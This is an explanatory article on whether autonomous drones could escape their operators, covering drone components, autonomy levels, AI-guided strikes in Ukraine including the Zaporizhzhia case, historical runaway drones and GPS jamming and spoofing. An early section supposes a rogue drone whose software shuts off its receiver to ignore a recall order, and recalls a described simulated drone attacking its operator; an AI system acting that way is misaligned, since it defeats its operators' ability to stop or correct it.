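# Could an autonomous drone go rogue, and how much physical capability does an AI need to do harm?

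## What does it mean for a drone to "go rogue"?

A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Drones include backpack-sized quadcopters that film weddings, small aeroplanes that survey farmland, and military aircraft used for surveillance and attack. People fly some by remote control from take-off to landing, while others follow a preset route. A small number of military drones carry software that chooses what to strike.

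The worry that an autonomous drone might "go rogue" combines two questions, whether a drone can escape or act against the people who operate it, and how much physical capability an AI system needs to do harm. These have separate answers. A hobbyist's quadcopter that blows out to sea has escaped completely but threatens hardly anyone, while a heavy armed drone under perfect control can kill dozens. Answering the first question also takes some knowledge of the machine, because the drone people imagine disobeying is a set of separate devices, most of which have no ability to disobey.

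### The parts, and what each one decides

We can say a drone "decides" something if we mean only that the output of one of its parts determines what happens next, with no person involved at that moment. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) finds that most drones, whatever their maker or purpose, have the same basic parts: a flight controller, sensors, actuators, and a communication module that exchanges signals with a ground station.

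An actuator turns a command into physical motion. On a drone, the main actuators are the motors that spin the propellers, and they only carry out commands. The flight controller is the onboard computer that keeps the aircraft stable by adjusting those motors many times a second. On a quadcopter, it compares the tilt measured by its sensors with the tilt the pilot has asked for, then speeds up or slows down each propeller to close the gap. Its decisions are limited to motor speeds. A person couldn't make these corrections fast enough, so even a drone under full manual control depends on a computer throughout its flight.

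Navigation software works out the aircraft's position and sets its heading, height and speed between points that a person chose. It usually relies on satellite positioning, and some military drones also match camera images of the ground with stored images of the terrain. If the calculated position is wrong, the flight controller will hold a steady course to the wrong place.

The radio link carries commands up to the drone and pictures and sensor readings down. It doesn't select the drone's actions either, but when the link is lost, another part of the system has to. In this condition, which operators call "lost link", the drone follows a response someone set in advance, such as hovering, landing or flying home.

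Many drones also carry a second, more powerful computer, called the companion computer. In the autopilot system that *ROSflight 2.0* (2025) describes, the flight controller collects sensor readings and drives the motors. The companion computer, which runs the Linux operating system, uses those readings to estimate the aircraft's position and motion, and sends commands back. It handles most of the autonomy, but a safety pilot can still fly the aircraft without it, with only limited autonomy. *Veloxity* (2026) describes autopilot software written in the Rust programming language that also leaves planning and high-level control to the companion computer.

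Designers use two computers because flight control needs precise timing, while other tasks need more computing power. *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (2026) puts the timing error of a standard flight-control chip at under 10 microseconds, but the chip lacks the memory and speed for image recognition or for mapping the surroundings in flight. A Linux computer can handle these tasks, but its timing is less precise. Some designers now simplify the hardware by running both jobs on one powerful chip, which risks unpredictable delays when the jobs compete for memory.

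On drones with a companion computer, that computer runs image recognition, planning and any choice of target. If a drone's software ever worked against its operator, it would be this kind of software, because a program that holds an angle of tilt contains nothing that represents an operator. In a system like ROSflight, a pilot with a working link can override the planning software through the separate flight controller. A one-chip design lacks that physical separation, so its builders would have to provide the safeguard another way.

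A drone comes down when its battery or fuel runs out, whatever its software does. Its payload is whatever it carries, such as a camera, a parcel or a warhead. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Ukrainian crews turn the same small quadcopter into an attack drone, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing what they attach to it. The payload often matters more than the software to how much harm a drone can do.

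### Four different events

People use "rogue" for at least four kinds of event, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The examples here are invented.

- A runaway drone flies on with nobody steering it, because its link, navigation or software has failed. Example: a survey quadcopter loses its radio link over a lake and drifts downwind until the battery dies.
- A drone can hit the wrong target while doing its job. Example: an armed drone on its way to a fuel lorry dives on a milk tanker with the same outline.
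- A hijacked drone has someone other than its rightful operator steering it. Example: a thief feeds a delivery drone false satellite signals and brings it down in his own yard.
- A rogue drone in the strict sense has software that pursues an end its operators did not set and works against their attempts to stop it. Example: a patrol drone's software has come to treat time in the air as the thing to maximise, and it shuts off the radio receiver when the recall order arrives.

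A drone is rogue only if it meets both parts of the strict definition. A drone that skips its landing command because of a bug is a runaway, since the bug serves no end. A drone whose software pursues the wrong end because someone described the task badly, but which lands when the operator tells it to, has a fault that the operator can fix. "Works against" doesn't imply malice or awareness, since a chess program works against its opponent's king without any ill will. The best-known story of a rogue drone came from a US Air Force colonel, who in 2023 described a simulated drone that attacked its own operator. He later said it was a thought experiment.

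All four can look the same from the ground. Suppose a drone ignores an order to return. Its antenna may have broken. An enemy may be jamming it by drowning out its radio signals, which makes it a runaway with a hostile cause. Or an enemy may be spoofing it, feeding it false signals that steer it elsewhere, which makes it a hijacked drone. Only inspecting the software could show that none of these had happened and that the program itself had acted to block the order.

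Odd behaviour may also fit none of the four. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test in western Ukraine in which light rain blurred a small attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for some 20 minutes. Its operators chose not to intervene, to see what would happen. The drone eventually corrected itself, found the practice target, a civilian car, and made a few swoops over it. A bystander might well have called it rogue for those 20 minutes, though its operators were watching the whole time.

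### The ladder of autonomy

A drone's functions can be automated separately, so it can have a great deal of autonomy in navigation and none in choosing targets. A drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", described the middle range of autonomy in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* as "auto tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance, and vision-based locking". Each of these automates one task rather than an entire attack.

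The least autonomous drones are piloted remotely. A person flies the aircraft, often using live video from its nose camera, and the onboard computer only keeps it level. If the link drops, nobody is steering. With more autonomy, the software flies a route or holds a position, while a person sets the destination and does all the looking. At the next stage, image recognition marks objects on the operator's screen, such as a vehicle under trees, and the operator chooses among them.

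The next step is last-mile guidance, in which software takes over the final part of an attack after a person has picked the target. The pilot clicks on an object in the video, and the drone keeps heading for it even after interference has cut the link. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking on any decent camera and does not call it a revolution. The rain-soaked drone in western Ukraine was testing a version that could extend last-mile guidance to a hundred kilometres or more. A more expensive reconnaissance drone had photographed the car from every angle, and the attack drone used the pictures to find that car, which a person had chosen.

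At the highest level of autonomy, no human chooses the target. Operators send the drone to an area, and its software looks for something that matches a category from its training. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used one such system, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian analysts found that it had no parts for communicating with an operator and enough computing power on board to run recognition software, and observers have reported that it selects targets independently. The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence of how the software chose targets, which has to be determined from the drone's behaviour or code. About a year earlier, CSIS had judged that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine.

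From the outside, a drone with last-mile guidance is hard to tell from one that chooses its own target. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that the two can share an airframe, a camera and a computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final choice. Investigators may have to work out from the wreckage which kind of drone it was.

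This step is the main dividing line in international debate. The most widely quoted wording comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, which says autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC's fuller position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), explains "without human intervention". A person activates the weapon, and after that, sensor readings (heat, shape, weight, sound) trigger the strike when they match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

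Under this wording, a drone is not an autonomous weapon just because it navigates by itself or "locks on" to a target that someone has already defined, so last-mile guidance does not count. Landmines do count, with or without AI, and so do some ship-defence guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves while a person stands by to cancel. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have such a supervisor, though mines are the main exception, and that many do not move. A drone at the top of the ladder with no link has no supervisor and can move.

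The definition is influential but not settled. US military policy, Directive 3000.09, uses almost the same words, yet Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. Ukraine has no formal definition, and CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any drone with some automatic function, so a drone described that way in a headline may not meet the definition. There is also no dedicated treaty, and the general laws of war apply in the meantime. In November 2026 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts particular kinds of arms, gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument. They did not agree to negotiate a binding one, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported, although 163 states had backed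 a call for negotiations the month before.

### Why autonomy is not disobedience

A higher place on the ladder does not mean a greater danger of rebellion. A landmine meets the ICRC's definition in full, since it "selects" its victim by weight or contact and no person approves the explosion, but it is not disobeying anyone.

A drone is autonomous to the extent that its operators leave choices open at launch, and disobedient if its software resists an order or an attempt to enforce one. If operators send a drone to destroy any tank in a certain valley and it destroys a tank there, it has chosen its target and followed its orders, even if the tank was a museum piece. The Russian drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 missed its target and struck an apartment building, according to the Hindustan Times. It failed to carry out its task, but nothing in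 that account suggests that the software resisted its operators. Responsibility for deaths in such cases lies with the people who launched the weapon with so much left open. The first version of the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) makes the same point, arguing that although some proponents talk of machines making a "decision", people always decide to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The dangers listed in its survey of military practice are strikes on someone who was not the intended target, hacking, spoofing, enemy deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons. The list does not include a weapon resisting its own side.

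A drone can also go rogue without choosing targets. An unarmed camera drone whose software blocked landing commands so it could keep filming would be rogue in the strict sense. Conversely, some of the most autonomous drones cannot disobey orders in flight because they have no receiver. Nobody can recall a V2U after launch, which is alarming, but it isn't disobeying because no order reaches it.

Autonomy and disobedience may not separate so cleanly. The vaguer the instruction, the harder it is to say whether the software has departed from it, and "find something worth hitting" is vague. A program with more room to choose also has more ways to reach an outcome nobody intended, so autonomy may create the conditions for disobedience without being the same thing. The problem is greatest for weapons that keep learning after launch. The ICRC warns that when machine learning lets a weapon's functioning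 change after activation, its user can no longer understand, predict or explain what it does, and it wants a ban on weapons that are unpredictable in this way. Even the operators might struggle to say whether such a weapon had done what they sent it to do, because its software would have changed somewhat since they tested it.

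## What do armed drones already decide for themselves?

Most public evidence about what armed drones decide for themselves comes from the war in Ukraine. Both armies routinely use last-mile guidance. Both have also tried a much smaller number of drones that pick their own targets, but most of the information about those comes from one side in the war or from drone makers.

### Last-mile guidance in daily use

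Once the pilot has marked a target on the screen, the software looks for the same object in each new camera frame and steers towards it, with or without a radio link. It does this only over the final several hundred metres, according to the British military broadcaster Forces News, cited by Litnarovych (2026) in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*.

The software therefore decides how to steer and, in effect, which part of the image is still the same vehicle. It could follow the wrong one, for instance if smoke hides the vehicle and a similar one drives out of the smoke. But a person has looked at the target and chosen it, and the software has only seconds in which to make such a mistake.

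The technique spread quickly. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that still needed an operator to identify targets and generally needed some communication with that operator. Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs, dates the technique's first large-scale use to 2025 on short-range explosive quadcopters and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

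Cheap add-on modules have helped make drones more autonomous. A module is a small chip loaded with software, sometimes with its own camera. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms design them to fit many machines, from quadcopters to gun turrets on ground vehicles. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells one from $150. Hindustan Times reports the company's claim that the module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers mostly train small models on small datasets. These models can recognise a few kinds of object but can't interpret the rest of the scene.

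Some systems leave more decisions to the software. The Decoder, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes Ukrainian missions in which one drone scouts a route to a Russian position and two more follow with explosives. A person marks the area to attack, and the drones decide which of them strikes and when. Most Ukrainian strikes with the American-made Hornet attack drone used "AI guidance and targeting", according to a source cited by the defence publisher Janes. That phrase doesn't make clear whether a person had picked each target, and much of the public record is similarly vague.

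### The Ukrainian ministry's figures and tests

Successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Trade and news outlets repeated the figure, including Defense Daily in *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, but they attribute it to the ministry and Brave1, the Ukrainian state's defence-technology cluster. Both want the army to buy more AI guidance modules.

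The ministry published no starting number, so the rise could be from a hundred strikes a month to a thousand or from a thousand to ten thousand. Ukrainian drone strikes overall also increased, from about 105,800 verified strikes in January to more than 200,000 in June, by the ministry's own count in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). If both figures are right, AI-guided strikes grew much faster than drone strikes as a whole, but their share of the total is unknown.

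The September announcement also described a trial, the first Ukraine had run on this scale with the same scenario for every maker. Seven companies entered multirotor drones larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kg. Each drone had to fly 2 km, find and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their modules for purchase.

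A system could pass while missing one time in three. The published criteria counted only hits and did not test whether a module would leave a civilian lorry alone. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) adds that the drone had to acquire the vehicle "independently", and that the pilot let go of the controls at that moment. The ministry insists that a human still makes the decision to strike, and in this trial letting go could count as that decision. A pilot who let go earlier, over a road with several vehicles on it, would be approving a strike on whatever target the software found. So whether a system counts as last-mile guidance or an autonomous weapon may depend as much on the crew's orders as on the module.

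Ukraine's forces use more than 70 AI and machine-vision systems against Russian targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, by the ministry's count.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target involves a Russian drone. The New York Times published an investigation of it on 24 August 2026, citing Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage.

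The aircraft was a version of the Molniya ("lightning"), a cheap plywood attack drone with a declared range of up to 40 km. An ordinary Molniya needs an operator and a radio link. The AI version carries a camera and an onboard computer and has no control antenna, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). Ukraine says Russia tested such drones in May in Zaporizhzhia, a city in the south-east of the country. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, announced that Russia had begun using them there in large numbers, according to Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026).

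On the evening of 6 July about six small drones flew into the city without transmitting radio signals. Their operators had set a petrol station 14 km from the front line as the destination. The software was meant to choose a target on arrival, and it most likely chose the station's propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and the other summaries describe the same division of decisions between the crew and the software.

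The drone hit the wall of an apartment building before it reached the tanks, and exploded near people who were sheltering there. The regional administration first reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, and said the strike was on the grounds of the petrol station, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026). The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Bubynets was in the second year of an accounting degree and also had a job, her university told OBOZ.UA in *У нее было много планов*.

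#### How sure is the attribution?

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists several pieces of evidence that the drones were autonomous, including that investigators found video cameras on them but no antennas for reaching an operator. As with the V2U, this is stronger evidence that no operator was steering than that the drones chose their own targets. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, from the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, raises the objection that a drone with no antenna could be flying a route that someone programmed before launch.

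Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside drones of this type. Nvidia says it makes the product for civilian users and does not sell it in Russia, though resellers do. According to Ukrainian officials, the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so specialists could read its contents. The specialists found terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack.

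This is the strongest evidence, and outsiders have seen only some of it. The Times's reporters saw and photographed modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed device was its own. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The analysis of its code therefore rests on Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side of the war. Beskrestnov reported that the AI Molniya carries a circuit that blows it up when someone opens the top cover, so more wreckage may be hard to get.

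The claim about the propane tanks is also only "most likely" true. Code can show which objects a drone would attack if it saw them, but none of the published accounts describes a recording of what this drone's software had selected in its last seconds. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack with fully autonomous targeting, though in Rzeczpospolita's account she said this was true only if the findings held up.

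Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the weapon a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. Both descriptions can be right, because the software probably made the final choice among objects that people had picked in advance, at a petrol station that people had also picked.

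The drone killed people because it missed, and a piloted drone can miss too. But a pilot watching the video might have seen people by the wall and turned away. A program that recognises propane tanks would not do this unless its makers had also trained it to recognise and avoid people, and no report of the code mentions such training.

### Ukraine's own trials

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, claims that Ukraine used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers in 2024. New Scientist reported his claim on 10 June 2026 in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, by Matthew Sparkes, after Kokhanovskyy spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* in Tom's Hardware, he said that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a setting he called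 "Terminator mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) places the one-off test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and says the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered. They had no video feed or other link. The company later sent piloted drones to look, and they found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

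Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed any of this. New Scientist's headline states the claim as fact, but it depends on one man's word. Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* notes that Ukrainian military officials did not answer the magazine's questions about the trial. Officials at a news conference said that humans have the final call. Two months after the article, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still introduced the claim with "if confirmed".

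Kokhanovskyy sells drones and has a reason to advertise what they can do. But his story embarrasses a government whose stated policy is that a human decides, which gives some reason to believe the trial took place. Its result is much less certain. Nobody watched the strikes, and shells, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers near Bakhmut, so something else may have killed the two people found dead. The later flight could also have missed something the quadcopters hit.

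If the account is accurate, the instruction was far broader than the one at Zaporizhzhia. The Russian crew sent its drone to a single address to look for certain kinds of object, while the Ukrainian crew's instruction covered everything the software could detect in an area, including any medic, soldier trying to surrender or resident who had refused to leave. Nobody knows how many such people were there, because nobody could see.

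More recently, Ukraine has tested drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. The evidence that these tests took place is stronger than for the 2024 trial, because Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, described them himself. According to Digital Trends, he said the drones struck fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. The claim about civilians is harder to check because Russia controls the territory.

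### Earlier and later claims

Two older cases often appear in lists of "firsts", and one comes from Libya. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used drones such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, against retreating soldiers a year earlier. The panel described these weapons as able to attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not establish that the drones had been flying in that mode, and it did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 acting on its own. Many headlines went further than the panel. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said afterwards that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to.

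The second is the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter whose software could recognise 64 types of military object, according to its maker. In October 2023 the company told New Scientist that the drone had attacked Russian targets on a small scale with no human oversight. As with the 2024 trial, the claim came from the manufacturer, and no one documented a particular strike.

Zaporizhzhia differs from both because investigators had a machine to take apart. Few later cases have evidence as good. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's claim that Russia used AI-driven V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. In late September, a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în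 războiul cu drone* links the strike to a new generation of Russian drones that can identify and track objects. But a Ukrainian air force colonel quoted there concedes that it is hard to judge how much Russia uses AI. It is not known whether a person or a program picked the locomotive.

### What people left to the software

In each of these cases, people decided to attack, chose where, and, by training the software, chose what kind of thing it would attack. The software decided the rest. In an ordinary last-mile strike, it steers for a few seconds. At Zaporizhzhia, it probably chose which object to hit at one petrol station. In the trial near Bakhmut, if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, it chose its targets from all the people and vehicles in a stretch of front line.

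The danger to bystanders grows with how much the crew leaves the drone to decide, and it also depends on who is nearby. A drone that looks for tanks over open steppe may put fewer civilians at risk than one that looks for propane tanks in a city, though both meet the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon. The Russian crew chose a petrol station in a city, and a better image classifier would not have made it a safer place to attack.

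No report describes a drone working against its own operators. This is weak evidence for drones without a radio, because they could not receive an order and so could not refuse one. The reported contents of the Zaporizhzhia module are stronger evidence. According to the Ukrainian account, it held pictures of terrain and code for recognising certain objects. A program like that can mistake a van for a fuel tank, but nothing in its reported contents represents the crew that launched it or an order to stop, and without that it cannot plan against the crew.

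## How have drones escaped their operators' control?

Drones escaped their operators' control long before any carried software that could choose a target. The usual causes are a lost radio link, a software bug, a bad sensor reading or enemy interference.

### What a drone does when the link drops

When a drone stops receiving commands, its software usually waits for a set time in case the gap is brief, then starts a lost-link procedure. In the simplest procedure, which Fortune (2017) describes as the typical response, a quadcopter hovers or a fixed-wing drone circles while the crew tries to reconnect. This keeps the aircraft near where the crew last saw it but burns fuel, so designers usually set a time limit, after which the drone does something else.

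Most camera quadcopters fly home when they lose their control link. They climb to a preset height, fly straight back to their recorded take-off point and land. Large military drones follow a similar but longer plan, a chain of waypoints leading to a place where another ground station can take control. The crew loads the waypoints and updates them during the mission.

Some small drones land where they are when they lose contact with their operator, which works over a field but not over a motorway or a lake. Long-range attack drones tend to keep flying. Their makers expect the enemy to block the radio, and some of these drones have no command link at all, so they fly the stored route to its end.

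Landing on the spot is the only one of these procedures that can work without a good estimate of the drone's position. The others also depend on a stored plan, which can go out of date. For example, if someone launches a quadcopter from a moving boat and the link fails ten minutes later, the drone returns to the launch point and lands in open water because the boat has moved on.

### When the procedure fails

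AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* lists the US Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter drone at 3,150 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes). On 2 August 2010, one took off on a test flight from Patuxent River, a naval air station in Maryland, and ground operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes later. Its lost-contact procedure should have turned it back to base but didn't run. FlightGlobal reports that the drone veered north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

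A Navy Fire Scout drone lost its control link and flew about 23 miles before operators regained control by switching to a different ground control station. That took some 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum, and by then the military had nearly sent fighters to intercept the drone. The Navy found a software anomaly that had let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedure, and it restricted the Fire Scout's flying. Without the anomaly, the lost link would have been a routine event. The aircraft could still obey commands once operators were able to send them.

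A bad sensor reading can defeat even a correct plan. To hover over a fixed point, the autopilot measures how far the drone has drifted and flies it back, using the compass to work out which way "back" is. Suppose the compass is wrong by an angle θ. Every correction then points θ away from the right direction. In a simple model, where the autopilot flies faster the farther it has drifted, the distance r from the point changes at the rate

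dr/dt = −k · r · cos θ

where k is the strength of the correction. With an accurate compass, cos θ is 1 and the drone goes straight back. With an error of 60° the cosine is 0.5, and the drone spirals inwards at half the pace. At 90° the cosine is zero and the drone circles the point without getting any closer. Beyond 90° the cosine turns negative, so each correction pushes the drone farther out, which calls for a bigger correction, which pushes it out faster. Hobbyists call this a "fly-away". Better autopilots guard against it by checking the compass against the direction in which the satellite position is moving.

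Sometimes nobody finds out what went wrong. In May 2009 a US Predator, a surveillance and attack drone with a wingspan of about 17 metres, lost the part of its link that sends data to its crew while supporting the war in Afghanistan. Without it, a crew can't see what its commands are doing. The aircraft did not return to base and searchers found no crash site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). Another Predator disappeared in September 2017, about 16 hours into a mission in the US military's Middle East region. Investigators blamed a lost satellite link that, for "unknown reasons", the crew could not re-establish, Aviation Today (2019) reported, and the aircraft's location was still unknown more than a year later.

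### Drones that kept going

The most famous early runaway drone was a Grumman Hellcat, a Second World War fighter that the US Navy had converted into a radio-controlled target. The Navy launched it from Point Mugu in California on 16 August 1956, and within minutes it was out of control and heading for Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* recounts that two Scorpion jets fired more than 200 rockets at it and missed every time. The Hellcat flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert. Nearly all the harm came from the rockets, which fell around the desert town of Palmdale, damaged property and started brush fires that burned more than 1,000 acres.

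On 13 September 2009, a US crew lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper, a larger successor to the Predator, on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The crew tried repeatedly to regain control while the drone flew towards Tajikistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010), which cites a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents. An F-15E fighter then shot it down. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says it hit a mountainside in the north of the country, with no reported civilian injuries. A Reaper normally stores a route to fly if it loses its control link, so a lost link alone does not explain why this one was heading out of the country. Either the stored route was wrong or the aircraft failed to follow it.

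A much smaller drone, a 450-pound RQ-7 Shadow used for reconnaissance, made the longest of these trips. On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona lost contact with it during a training flight. They searched and found nothing, and the Army concluded that it had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. Nine days later a hiker found it in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, about 600 miles (970 km) away, with one wing missing. Fortune adds that it must have flown above 12,000 feet to clear the mountain ranges. Something on board kept the aircraft level for hours while nobody was steering it.

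The soldiers were looking in the wrong state partly because the Shadow's published range is so short. Fortune gives 77 miles and CBS News gives about 134. Figures that low presumably describe how far the drone can operate from its ground station, a limit that no longer applies once the drone loses contact with the station.

### How far a runaway can get

The farthest a runaway can travel is its speed over the ground multiplied by the time its fuel or battery has left:

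maximum distance = speed × remaining endurance

A small camera quadcopter flying at 50 km/h with 20 minutes of battery can travel at most about 17 km in still air. A 30 km/h tailwind would extend that to about 27 km. A Reaper cruises at about 300 km/h, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2009), so with five hours of fuel it can fly about 1,500 km, roughly 90 times as far as the quadcopter in still air. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the region in which the Reaper might come down is roughly 8,000 times larger.

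The same calculation explains why searchers could not find the 2017 Predator. That model could stay airborne for about 24 hours and cruised at about 135 km/h. After 16 hours, it might have had eight hours left, enough to fly more than 1,000 km in any direction. The Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours, so to cover 600 miles it must have averaged at least 67 miles an hour in a nearly straight line, and it probably used almost all its fuel.

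This is an upper limit, and most runaway drones fall well short of it. A drone that circles after losing its control link may use all its fuel without leaving the area.

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Tupolev Tu-141 crashed in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. The Tu-141 is a Soviet reconnaissance drone from the Cold War, 14 metres long and weighing more than six tonnes. Outlook India reported that it entered Croatia from Hungary at 700 km/h and had flown at least 560 km, which would take at least 48 minutes at that speed. It spent seven minutes in Croatian airspace, according to the Croatian government's *This kind of incident cannot happen again, closer cooperation is needed*. It crashed near a student residence that housed 4,500 people and damaged nearly 100 parked vehicles, but injured nobody, according to AFP's *Drone that crashed in Zagreb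 carried a bomb* (2022).

Explanations of the crash changed as the evidence came in. The government first said that the drone had run out of fuel, and NATO's secretary-general said five days after the crash that it was unarmed. Investigators then found traces of an aircraft bomb. Prosecutors later concluded that something had disrupted the automatic landing sequence, according to Total Croatia News' *Drone Crashed Due to Disrupted Automatic Landing Sequence, Prosecutor’s Office Says*. The drone had begun a landing manoeuvre near the city, which would be unusual for a weapon that had reached its target.

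Russia and Ukraine each denied launching the Tu-141 that reached Zagreb and accused the other, RFE/RL reported. Jennings (2022), writing for Janes, points out that the drone's published range of 1,000 km is too short to reach Zagreb from Russian territory. Since nobody has admitted to launching it, outsiders don't know where its stored route was supposed to end, so they can't tell whether it escaped control or followed a badly chosen route.

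### Jamming and spoofing

Most drones rely on navigation satellites, such as America's GPS and Europe's Galileo, which orbit about 20,000 km up and broadcast precise time signals. A receiver calculates its location by comparing how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive, as WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) explains. The timing must be extremely precise because radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second. The signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them.

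Jamming stops a drone's satellite navigation receiver from producing a position, so the drone falls back on its other instruments, chiefly its compass and motion sensors. These can hold a heading but can't detect a steady crosswind. If a 20 km/h wind blows across the drone's path for three hours, the drone ends up 60 km off course while its instruments show it flying straight.

Spoofing replaces the real signals with imitations. Suppose a false signal makes the receiver calculate a position 10 km west of the drone's true position. The autopilot turns east to get back on its route, and when the calculated position is on the route again, the drone is 10 km too far east. The navigation software has worked correctly with false information, and anyone watching the drone's reported position on a map would see nothing wrong.

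An enemy can also jam the command link, which triggers the lost-link procedure. If the enemy jams satellite navigation at the same time, the drone lacks the position it needs for the "fly home" procedure.

### The strays over the Baltic

The biggest set of recent cases comes from northern Europe. In July 2025, two Gerbera drones of Russian origin crossed into Lithuania from Belarus, and searchers found one, with about two kilograms of explosives, some 100 km inside the country. That August, fragments of a Ukrainian drone turned up in Estonia, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026).

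More drones strayed in 2026 as Ukraine attacked Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea. Within roughly 48 hours in late March, drones came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. The one in Estonia hit the chimney of the Auvere power station, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga, the Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. Some of Ukraine's targets were up to 1,000 km from its territory, and over that distance an uncorrected heading error of less than three degrees would make a drone miss by 50 km.

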